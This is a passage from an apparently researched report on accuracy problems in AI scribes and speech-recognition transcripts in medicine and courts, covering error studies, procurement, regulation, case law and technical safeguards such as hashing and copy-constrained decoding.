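| Biro et al | 44 | 2.9 errors per note | 54% for one product, 83% for the other |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per note, depending on the product | 84% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | 26% of key details missing or wrong | 76% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | 31% of notes with at least one verified error | 23% |

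### Why the counts differ

The last row has a much lower share of omissions because Fox and colleagues used a much stricter method. An AI model first searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the more important candidates, 5,898 in all, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 survived, including some duplicates. An omission is easy to refute by arguing that the note didn't need the detail.

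To measure how much this strictness mattered, the researchers gave 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes to one of the same models with a more lenient instruction, to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. Under the strict method, 27.8% of these notes contained an error. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the same notes did. When a hospital compares two companies' error rates, the difference may therefore reflect how each company defines an error.

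Doctors' standards seem closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians, working separately and without knowing which candidates had survived, judged 32 of 33 surviving candidates to be real errors, as well as all 13 rejected candidates they assessed. Those 13 came from candidates that the models had rated as important, so they don't represent everything the method rejected. But they suggest that 31% is too low by a practicing clinician's standards.

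The test may have exaggerated the problem because the scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 25%.

Changes in certainty are especially hard to count. The strict method confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of suspected cases in which a plan or possibility had been recorded as fact. Reviewers can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but they may disagree about whether "we might try" differs materially from "we will". An error rate based on such a method will therefore include most wrong doses but may miss many changes in certainty.

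### Ontario's tests of 20 approved scribes

Public purchasers also need to decide how much accuracy matters. Supply Ontario, a government purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which healthcare providers could buy AI scribes. It had sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings and asked medical professionals to assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed their comments for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

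| Problem in the notes | Approved scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Fabricated information or added to the treatment plan | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health issues or key details about them in both tests | 6 of 20 |

The fabrications included blood tests and referrals to therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes contained "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. This is a standard phrase in medical notes, and it could persuade the next doctor that an examination had ruled out a lump.

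Supply Ontario saw these errors and approved the products anyway, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 points, or 30%. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum score for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on accuracy and still pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the combined weight of its mandatory and scored requirements was appropriate. It did agree to set minimum scores in future purchases.

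The results are a good reason to test a scribe before buying it, but they can't show how often these products make errors in clinics. Each product processed only two recordings. For example, if most of the drug errors involved one name that was hard to hear, the test would reveal little about other drugs. The auditor also did not compare the notes with ones doctors wrote from the same recordings.

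Vendors generated the notes themselves and submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. Nobody watched the process, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, which would make the products look better than they were. But the approved products became available in April 2025, and current versions may be more accurate.

### What GPs report

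Surveys can cover far more consultations than a laboratory test, but they count only the errors that someone noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK in August 2025, and 141 of them were using an AI scribe.

Among the users, 32% saw errors often or always, 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor, and 14% considered them significant to critical. Most users corrected errors often or almost always, and 41% corrected nearly every document.

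GPs most often associated errors with consultations that involved several people (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language wasn't English (31%). More people in the room make it harder to work out who is speaking, and a long history gives the model more to cut.

Two of the written comments describe something close to normalization. One GP complained that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". Another wrote that the scribe "makes every consult look the same", and that this made reviewing old notes less useful. If these GPs are right, a scribe can make a record less informative even when each sentence is defensible. Only 29 users left comments, so the survey can't show how many GPs share this view.

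The sample probably favours people who like the technology, since GPs chose whether to take part and the users were early adopters. About 86% of them used the same product, Heidi Health. The researchers relied on what GPs reported and did not check any notes, so a GP who overlooked a plausible wrong drug name would have reported no error.

### What patients report

Patients know what they said and which drugs they take, so they may notice errors that a doctor missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began studying AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), it commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 patients' stories.

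The poll measured opinion, not the accuracy of the notes. In it, 69% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the clinician clearly committed to checking its output. Nearly 90% of those who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used. Some of their clinicians may not have used one, but patients who don't know that software wrote their notes have less reason to check them.

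One of the 44 stories came from a healthcare professional who, as a patient, received a summary with a wrong diagnosis. The patient noticed and reported the mistake, and staff eventually corrected it but called it "a typo". Healthwatch quotes the patient without naming the condition. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a report in the *Guardian*, identifies it as demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe had dropped the word "null".

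Doctors more often write "no demyelination", so a model that favors common wording might have removed "null" as an error. Alternatively, the speech recognizer may have missed the word. Either way, the remaining word, "demyelination", was a real diagnosis that made sense in a hospital letter, and a patient without medical training might well have believed it.

The Next Web describes other cases the watchdog found. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. In a third case, the summary omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

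People with something to report were more likely to send in a story, so the 44 accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate. The accounts also included praise, and one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

Similar errors can arise when software summarizes documents instead of conversations. Fortune (2025) reviewed an NHS patient's record that wrongly listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with doses of medication. The record gave its source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The address is obviously invented, but the diagnoses and doses would have looked normal without it.

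### Time saved and errors in clinicians' own notes

Clinicians have good reasons to use AI scribes despite these errors. In the GP survey, 80% of users said they spent less time on documentation, and 70% said they had a lower mental workload during consultations. More than half rated the notes better than standard ones. Blease and colleagues suggest that editing a draft is quicker than writing from scratch, which would explain how GPs can make frequent corrections and still save time.

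An evaluation supporting the NHS rollout covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. It found that appointments were 8.2% shorter and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, according to *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026). Hassey and Gooch, both doctors, accept these figures but argue that clinicians also lose something valuable when AI writes the note, because writing it is part of how they think about a case.

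Clinicians' own notes also contain mistakes. Blease and colleagues cite a US survey in which one in five patients who read their notes reported an error, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. They suggest that AI scribes may produce fewer errors than existing methods. But the evidence is weak, because they compare errors that patients found in one country with errors that doctors found in another.

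Studies that compare AI and human notes directly are less favourable to AI. Fox and colleagues cite two such studies. In a 2025 study by Palm and others, some of whom worked for a scribe company, reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. In a 2026 comparison by Reddy and others, 30 raters who didn't know who had written each note scored notes by eleven AI scribes below notes by 18 people on every measure of quality.

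Neither study settles the question. The first found fabrications in a fifth of physicians' notes, so its standard may have counted reasonable inferences as fabrications. The second measured quality instead of counting errors, covered only five cases and probably gave its human writers more time than a doctor has between patients. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, summarizes other research in which AI notes scored well for organization and thoroughness and reviewers often preferred them. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six scribes tested were rated good or excellent, although none was consistently free of errors.

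Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians, which is a fair reading of the evidence. A convincing test would compare AI-drafted notes, after clinicians had corrected them, with notes that similar clinicians wrote themselves on ordinary working days.

### Medical-device rules

In April 2025, NHS England told health services to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices, a rule that Ontario's auditor held up as an example. In June, according to Blease and colleagues, NHS England told staff to stop using unregistered products immediately.

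The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on July 29, 2026. Under this guidance, most basic AI scribes are not medical devices.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarizes it for a clinician to review | No |
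| Drafts a letter or suggests codes for conditions named aloud, for review | No |
| Produces the same summary, but the maker claims it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves the record and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The guidance therefore treats transcription and summarizing alike, even though summarizing gives the software more chances to change the meaning. Classification depends on the product's intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising.

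An unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose, so a summarizing scribe would not become a medical device just because it occasionally invents a diagnosis, as four did in Draper and colleagues' test. But the MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to reduce known risks such as fabrication before relying on warnings.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. It also worries that responsibility will fall mainly on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics argue that doctors are not trained to judge the accuracy of these products. The argument for the MHRA's approach is that a note is an administrative document and a clinician still makes the medical decisions, but the strength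 of this argument depends on how well the clinician reviews the note.

### Clinician review and sign-off

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, states that users must review, validate and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It says hospital boards should make sure staff are trained and know how to report incidents. Their contracts should also let them monitor performance, including when a supplier updates its AI model.

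In Ontario, official guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but AI scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. The auditor recommended a mandatory confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors to see whether future purchases could include one. This step would record who approved the note, but a hurried doctor could still confirm without reading it.

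Research on earlier forms of dictation suggests that reviewers miss many errors. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which clinically significant errors remained after a professional transcriptionist and a physician had checked the notes. Across other studies, between 4.8% and 71% of signed dictated notes contained errors. In a simulation, clinicians also frequently overlooked important errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

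The measured error rate can depend heavily on the reviewer. In a 2026 study by a scribe company, cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help flagged errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The software may have been too sensitive, or the clinicians may have missed real errors, and it isn't possible to tell which from these figures alone.

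Omissions are probably the hardest errors for clinicians to catch when they review a note, because they have to remember a detail that isn't on the page. An invented detail is at least there for them to question. Reviewing the note soon after the consultation, while their memory is fresh, should help with both.

Clinicians can check some details against other records instead of relying on memory. A prescribing system holds the drug and dose, and a laboratory or scan report holds the result. If someone had compared the summary with the original result before sending it, the patient in the demyelination case would have been spared the false diagnosis. Healthwatch has asked regulators to require staff to check AI summaries and to set out how they should do it.

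## Errors found in court and police transcripts

A court reporter or transcriber certifies that a transcript is correct, much as a doctor approves an AI-drafted note by signing it. The court reporter's certificate has more legal force than the doctor's signature, because courts presume that a certified transcript is correct and require anyone who disputes it to prove it wrong.

### How a transcript becomes official

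In many courtrooms a stenographer types shorthand on a special machine, and software turns the shorthand into English almost immediately. According to the ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI*, stenographers can take down more than 225 words a minute. The machine time-stamps every stroke, so the reporter can match the text to an audio recording if one exists. A stenographer who doesn't catch an answer can also ask the witness to repeat it.

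Other courts record the hearing, and a typist transcribes the recording later if a transcript is needed. The typist can replay the recording but can't ask the witness anything, and may not have attended the hearing. Speech recognition fits easily into this arrangement because it can produce a first draft for the typist to correct.

The NCRA, the stenographers' association, argues that a transcript doesn't comply with Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 80 if it was typed by anyone other than the person who made the recording. Under that rule, a party can prove stenographically reported testimony at a later trial with a transcript "certified by the person who reported it". The argument seems weak, because the rule covers stenographic testimony and doesn't mention recordings, which federal law also allows.

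Court reporters sign more than one kind of certificate. On the *Transcript Order Form* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, for example, the reporter confirms delivery by certifying that the transcript is complete and filed, and enters the number of pages. For accuracy, the parties rely on the certificate at the end of the transcript.

### What an appeal court can do about a faulty record

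Donnell, a litigant, asked a trial court to correct the transcript of a settlement hearing. The judge reviewed the transcript, "which under law is deemed prima facie correct" (correct unless someone proves otherwise), and found no errors. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2004) agreed. Donnell may have been wrong about what people said, but a litigant with a valid complaint would have faced the same presumption.

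Someone who appeals without a transcript is in a worse position. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2007) could not review a prisoner's complaints about rulings at his trial because the prisoner, Brown, had not supplied the transcript.

If part of a transcript is missing, a court can order the rest and hear further argument. The Indiana Court of Appeals did something similar in 2022, when it reopened a man's appeal and let him file an extra brief based on the missing pages. It then upheld his conviction, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA reopens appeal based on missing transcript but affirms drug dealing conviction*.

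If nobody can recover the missing part of a record, the court may order a new trial. The ABA Journal describes a Cleveland case in which the trial court did not switch on its recording system until the prosecution had begun cross-examining. The appeal court decided that it could not meaningfully review the conviction and ordered a new trial. A North Carolina court also ordered a new trial after faulty equipment lost crucial parts of a victim's testimony.

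In every case that led to a remedy, part of the record was visibly missing. A normalized answer leaves no gap, so the record is presumed correct, and the person misquoted has to notice the change and then find evidence of the original words.

### The Indiana footnote

On July 23, 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State*, the appeal of a man who had sold drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. Judge Paul Felix criticized the trial transcript in a footnote to the opinion, which 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* attributes to him. *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), a post on the criminal defense lawyer's blog Simple Justice, quotes the footnote at length.

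Felix called the transcript "far from the best". He cited four places where typos changed the meaning of testimony, a question or an objection, and others where the names of witnesses and lawyers were wrong. Three passages appeared under the wrong speaker:

| Passage | Probable speaker | Speaker in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A motion | The prosecution | The trial court |
| An objection | The defense | The bailiff |
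| The prosecution's closing argument | The prosecution | The trial court |

Felix inferred from these errors that "generative artificial intelligence may have assisted with the preparation of this transcript". He wrote that anyone who uses AI must proofread the result, but he did not condemn its use. Despite the errors, the court could still review the case, in which the sentence was 40 years.

The transcript attributes the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge. A judge arguing for a conviction would be an obvious ground for appeal, but readers were unlikely to take the attribution literally, because judges don't deliver the prosecution's closing argument. Felix could work out who had probably spoken from what they said. This would have been harder if the software had put a lawyer's suggestion, such as "He was angry", under a witness's name, since either might have said it.

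Linguists objected to the phrase "generative artificial intelligence". *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that the errors almost certainly came from a speech recognizer whose draft the court reporter failed to correct. The post adds that recognizers and the software that works out who is speaking are technically similar to chatbots, but that people don't use them to generate new text.

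Software usually separates voices in its own step, which can fail even if every word is right. Such a failure is the more likely explanation for the wrong speakers. Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026) adds that automated systems assign a speaker even when voices overlap, whereas a person listening live could ask who spoke or note that it was unclear. Prevail sells transcription with human review, so it has an interest in making this point.

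The typos are harder to explain. As one commenter on Language Log noted, some speech recognition products include a large language model, and the court reporter might also have used an AI assistant to revise the draft. A tired typist could have made the same mistakes without AI. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to compare the passages with a recording and find out which tools the reporter used. The footnote is therefore good evidence that a badly checked transcript reached an appeal court, but weak evidence that a language model rewrote testimony.

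### When a transcript affects the right to a lawyer

A federal case in Michigan provides clearer evidence, because the prosecution said AI had made the transcript and the judge listened to the recording. In *U.S. v. Smith*, detectives interviewed a man who was later charged with sexually exploiting children. In the AI transcript, he says, "But I need to have an attorney here." On the recording, he asks, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Judge Terrence Berg corrected the error in a footnote to his decision of June 15, 2026, which eDiscovery Today (2026) quotes.

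The software got one word out of eight wrong and turned a question into a statement. This matters because US police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but can continue if the request is ambiguous. Smith's lawyers wanted the judge to exclude what he had told the detectives, but Berg found that Smith had never clearly asked for a lawyer and allowed the prosecution to use the interview.

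Even the mistaken wording might not have secured Smith's right to counsel. Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that courts apply the test for requesting a lawyer so strictly that hardly any ordinary request passes it. But a judge who relied on the transcript would still have had to decide whether "I need to have an attorney here" was clear enough.

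This error happened to favour the defendant. The opposite error, turning a demand for a lawyer into a question, would be just as easy to make and would favour the police. Both sides and the judge could also consult the audio of Smith's interview, and the prosecution supplied the transcript only as an aid to listening. Appeal judges normally work from the trial transcript alone, so they would have less chance of catching the same mistake.

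In the Louisiana case *State v. Demesme* (2017), court papers record the suspect, Warren Demesme, as saying in a police interview, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". With a comma before the last word, this is a request for a lawyer that ends with "dawg", a slang term of address like "man". The state's supreme court declined to hear Demesme's appeal. Justice Scott Crichton agreed with that decision and wrote that an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" did not amount to a request for counsel.

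Demesme had begun with "if y'all think I did it", and this condition may have weakened his request more than the missing comma did. Still, the case shows how much can depend on spelling and punctuation, which the human transcriber or speech recognizer has to choose, rather than the speaker. Most accuracy scores ignore punctuation, so a system that wrote "a lawyer dog" would be marked as perfect, or as having made one spelling error if the reference had "dawg".

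### What case reports can't measure

These cases show that errors reach official records and that a single word can bear on someone's rights, but not how often such errors occur. An error appears in a case report only if someone noticed it and a judge thought it worth mentioning.

Lawyers are supposed to check transcripts for errors, but Simple Justice points out that many don't bother and others can't remember exactly who said what. A defendant who appeals often has a new lawyer, who wasn't at the trial and can't tell from the transcript which lines are wrong. The new lawyer could ask the trial lawyer, but the client may have just fired that person.

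Case reports probably overrepresent absurd errors relative to the plausible ones that a language prior tends to produce, because absurd errors are easier to notice. A reader is more likely to catch an objection attributed to the bailiff than "about ten" where the witness said "at ten".

The software is also usually unknown. In the Michigan case the prosecution disclosed that AI had made the transcript, but Felix had to guess which software had been used. When nobody discloses the tool, readers may mistake an AI error for a typist's, or the reverse. A court that needs error rates has to turn to controlled tests, such as Harrington's experiments with recordings that resemble police interviews.

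### How accurate are human transcribers?

The ABA Journal reports that court reporters aim to get 99% of words right, according to Kristin Anderson, president of the NCRA in 2024. At that rate, a 10,000-word transcript would contain about 100 errors. Human errors can be as strange as software errors. Lorek's *Brace for Transcript Errors?* describes a Nevada court reporter who heard "countermotion to compel" and wrote "a motion from hell".

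Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. The NCRA's white paper cites a Stanford study in which leading speech recognizers made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, with error rates of about 40% for Black men and 20% for white men. The white paper also mistakenly gives rates of 35% for white women and 19% for Black women, which are the study's averages for all Black speakers and all white speakers, respectively.

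Human court reporters have similar trouble with African American English. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones, Jessica Kalfeld and colleagues played recordings of 83 sentences in the dialect to 27 court reporters who worked in Philadelphia. The reporters transcribed each sentence and then paraphrased it to show whether they had understood it. They got 82.9% of the words right, although certification requires at least 95% accuracy. They transcribed 59.5% of the sentences without error and correctly paraphrased about a third.

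The sentences came without the context that reporters have in court, where they can also interrupt, so accuracy may be higher at a real hearing. But the low score for paraphrasing suggests that many of the reporters didn't know the dialect's grammar, and a reporter who wrongly believes they understood a sentence has no reason to interrupt.

These figures can't be compared directly with the Stanford ones because the recordings were different and recognizers have improved since. A fair comparison would give the same testimony to court reporters and current software, then count the errors that changed the meaning. The Philadelphia test does show that a human transcript is not automatically a reliable reference when the transcriber doesn't share the speaker's dialect.

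Police transcribers also know what the case is about, and this can work much like a language prior. Harrington's evidence to the House of Lords includes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing weights of drugs. An independent expert, Richard Rhodes, found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. People can also fabricate text, as AI does. Rhodes has seen police transcripts with words where the recording contains no speech.

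Listeners depend more on context as the sound gets worse. To limit the influence of context, Harrington explains, experts start without any information about the case and write several drafts before they learn more. Rhodes estimates that this work takes 60 to 100 times the length of an indistinct recording, so a ten-minute recording could take more than ten hours. Most recordings never reach an expert, and no national guidance exists for the police employees who transcribe them instead.

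Transcription software isn't biased by a theory of the case, which is an advantage, but its errors can still fit one. In a test on a phone recording from a noisy pub, one commercial system transcribed "onion bhaji" as "Nicki Minaj", and another transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". A detective would probably dismiss the first error but might take the second as a lead in a drugs investigation.

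### Court reporters and courts that can't find enough of them

The strongest argument for stenographers is that they are in the room, where they can interrupt a witness who mumbles and note who is speaking when two people talk at once. They can also answer for the transcript later under their own name. The NCRA objected on these grounds when county courts in Ohio began to use AI. "Care, custody, and control are lost when AI is implemented in a courtroom," Anderson said in an NCRA statement (2024).

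Stenographers are also fast. The NCRA estimates that an average typist needs four hours for each hour of audio, while a stenographer can deliver a full day's testimony shortly after the hearing ends. Lawyers need that speed during a trial. At the 2023 murder trial of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer, the defense ordered a rough transcript made from a digital recording of an earlier day. The ABA Journal reported that its quality was so poor that those involved considered it "not of much use".

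Many of the association's other examples concern failed recordings. In one, a lawyer lost a domestic violence case because 55 pages of testimony were missing from a remote deposition. This is a good reason to have someone monitor the equipment, but it has little to do with whether software can transcribe a successful recording. The association also warns that people can edit digital audio or clone a voice. That risk is real, but it requires deliberate tampering, whereas speech recognition software can change testimony without anyone intending it.

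For courts that can't find enough reporters, the alternative is often no record. Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told* describes a hearing at which two legal nonprofits asked California's highest court to give low-income litigants in civil cases a right to electronic recording whenever no court reporter is available. Without a record, a tenant or parent may be unable to challenge a ruling on appeal, much as Brown was.

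Shortages extend beyond court reporters. In a 2025 survey of US state courts described by Thomson Reuters, 68% of judges and court professionals said their courts had been short of staff in the past year, and 61% expected this to continue. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (October 2026) called AI-assisted transcription a promising way to make transcripts more available, but also reported risks.

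The nonprofits in California asked for recordings, not AI transcripts. A recording preserves hesitations and dialect, and anyone who doubts a transcript can check it against the recording. Tony Douglass, chief executive of For The Record, which sells recording systems to courts, makes a similar argument in the ABA Journal. His company links each word of an automatic draft to the matching point in the audio and video. A court that needs a certified transcript can send the draft to a firm of human transcribers.

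Douglass also says that his company doesn't use the predictive methods available in speech recognition. What this means in practice is unclear, since recognizers generally have to estimate which words are likely. A court would do better to test the drafts than to rely on his description. The link to the audio is valuable however the software works, because it lets people check a disputed line quickly.

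The NCRA cites a Washington State staffing study, prompted by a question to Pierce County's court, which concluded that electronic recording would save very little. The result may depend on local wages and on how many hearings need a transcript. The cost comparison doesn't matter to a court that can't hire a stenographer at any salary it can afford.

### The 2026 bill in Congress

In March 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman introduced H.R. 7997, which would have a task force study these questions. The House bill went to committee, and there is a companion bill in the Senate, S. 4154. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

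The U.S. House of Representatives' *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Justice Department appoint 15 people, four from the federal government and eleven from outside it. The outside members could not work for or represent companies that sell AI. They would include a civil liberties specialist, a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defective record, and a member of a professional association for court record-making. That last member could be a stenographer, who, like the AI companies, would have a financial interest in the group's conclusions.

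The task force would have 18 months to report, and the bill would not restrict speech recognition in the meantime. Its work would include finding out whether the software changes the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment. The bill does not explicitly ask it to test human court reporters on the same speech. Without that comparison, even if the software had a high error rate, a court would not know whether replacing it with a person would help.

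They would also consider whether transcripts should carry a permanent label if software created or modified them, and whether each file should list the tool, its version and "any changes made by such technology". With a record of the tool and version, Felix would not have had to guess, and researchers could connect errors to particular products.

A list of changes is harder to provide for a transcript than for a corrected draft. When a language model corrects a draft, software can save both versions and mark every difference. A speech recognizer has no earlier text to compare with its output, so if it turns "Do I need" into "But I need", only someone who listens to the recording can find the error.

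## Tests of safeguards where any edit is a defect

Suppose a speech recognizer makes one silent edit per 1,000 words. A 10,000-word transcript, roughly an hour of testimony, would then contain ten on average, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves two. If the edits fall at random, the number left follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none remain is

P(0) = e^(−2) ≈ 14%

About six in seven such transcripts would still contain at least one edit after the review. For a 90% chance of a transcript with no edits, the reviewer would have to catch 99 of every 100.

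An 80% catch rate is slightly optimistic even for trained people. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, had two annotators separately mark the errors in 33 medical notes. The paper reports that each missed 21.7% of the errors the other found. Its counts imply that each missed about 32% on average, since both annotators found 171 errors and another 158 were found by only one of them. Of the errors only one annotator found, 80% were minor changes to ordinary English words, as many normalizations are.

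The Poisson estimate, however, may understate the share of transcripts without errors. In the full set of 217 notes, an average of 2.1 errors per note remained after a transcriptionist had edited them, almost the same as in the example. The formula predicts that 12% of such notes would have no errors, but about 41% had none. The notes ranged from 59 to 1,911 words, and some doctors presumably dictated less clearly than others, so the errors were concentrated in certain notes. A court might likewise get more error-free transcripts than the formula predicts, while people who mumble or speak an unfamiliar dialect get more than their share of the errors.

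### Copying digital text with ordinary software

Copying a source that is already digital text doesn't require a language model. Haque and colleagues, whose models failed to copy long lists of numbers, recommend using the model only to plan the work and leaving the copying and checking to ordinary software. For example, a model could find the passage a lawyer wants and return only its position, such as "lines 212 to 240", and a program would copy those lines. The model might still choose the wrong lines, but it couldn't change their wording.

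The same division of labour works for splitting a case file by subject. The model assigns each paragraph to a subject, and a program moves the paragraphs into new files. The program then checks that every paragraph of the original appears exactly once in those files.

An office that receives a copy can compare it with the source character by character. If the office does not have the source, it can compare hashes instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and the chance that an accidental edit would leave the code unchanged is negligible. A clerk can store the code when a witness signs a statement, then recalculate it from a copy years later. If the two codes differ, the clerk knows that something has changed but needs the original to find out what. Ordinary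 software needs to calculate both codes, because a language model might make up a plausible one.

Exact comparison also flags differences that no reader can see. Computers can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and different systems end lines differently. An office can convert both files to one standard form before comparing them, but it should keep the list of conversions very short. A long list would hide real edits, as the normalization rules for scoring speech recognition do.

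A matching hash shows only that the copy is identical to the source file. If a recognizer dropped "not" from the source transcript, a perfect copy will lack it too.

### Copy-constrained decoding

Sometimes a model has to write the copy itself, for instance when it quotes a clause in the middle of an explanation. Software can then restrict which words the model may write next, a technique called copy-constrained decoding. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a version called CopyGen that works with an existing model without changing it. It follows these steps:

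1. The model writes normally, one token at a time. After each token, the software finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If this is shorter than five tokens, the model continues normally.
2. Once the stretch reaches five tokens, a small trained network decides whether to start copying. A second network estimates how many more tokens to copy.
3. The software takes that many tokens from the source and runs them through the model, which gives every possible next token a score.
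4. For each source token, the software calculates a margin, which is the token's score minus the score of the best alternative. A third network adds a correction to the margin.
5. The software copies the source tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less. If it can't copy any, the model writes one token itself, with some extra adjustment to the scores of tokens from the source. Then the process repeats.

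Suppose the source says "Ms Thomsen signed it" and the model scores "Thompson" 0.5 higher than "Thomsen". (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token.) The margin for "Thomsen" is then −0.5, and the model alone would write the wrong name. A correction of 1.2 from the network raises the margin to 0.7, so the software copies "Thomsen". The correction must be negative where the quotation ends. If the next sentence of the source has a margin of 0.3, a correction of −1 lowers it to −0.7 and the copying stops.

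The correction has to depend on the context, because altered words and missed endings both occur when the margin is close to zero. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, one model's share of exact copies on three practical tasks rose from 58.0% to 59.5%. With the trained network, it rose to about 73%.

The tests of CopyGen used three small open models, which had to copy contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, computer code and random strings that looked like encryption keys. The tests also included fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The table gives the average share of copies that were exact.

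| Source | Original models | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random strings | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

CopyGen raised the original models' average by a relative 35% and made copying about 15 times faster. But after fine-tuning, nearly all of its benefit was on random strings. It added only 0.2 percentage points on contracts and articles, the sources most like official records. An office that could fine-tune a model on its own kind of document would gain much more from fine-tuning than from CopyGen.

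Despite their very low scores on contracts, the models probably changed words in fewer than 86% of the clauses. They also had to find the requested clauses and put them into a structured data format, and a copy that stopped a sentence too early counted as a failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of three larger or commercial models in the test, copied 99.2% of the random strings exactly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. It could evidently copy difficult text, so its trouble with contracts may have been mostly in choosing where to start and stop or in following the format.

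CopyGen can't guarantee an exact copy. In copying mode it writes only tokens from the source, but the model writes the first few tokens of each quotation on its own. The model also takes over whenever the software rejects a source token, and it may then write "Thompson" after all. Even if each passage had a 95.2% chance of being copied exactly, a document with 20 quotations would have only a 37% chance of being free of errors, assuming that errors are independent. One of the models copied all 250 random strings perfectly with CopyGen, but a system that fails on an average of one string in 100 would also have about an 8% chance of copying all 250 perfectly.

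The small networks also need training on the kind of document they will be used on. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model's networks on only articles and code, CopyGen did not improve that model's accuracy on contracts. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an office that uses a commercial chatbot can't add it.

### Telling a model not to correct a page

A scanned page has no digital text to compare with the output. The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction, and Lee and colleagues tested one on two small vision-language models, using English pages the researchers had altered. In a new prompt, they warned the models that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told them to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared without correcting any words.

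With the instruction, the alterations caused 30% to 48% fewer errors, depending on the model and the type of alteration. But the instruction raised the error rate on clean pages. The table gives the total word error rate, which is the sum of the clean-page error rate and the errors that the alterations caused.

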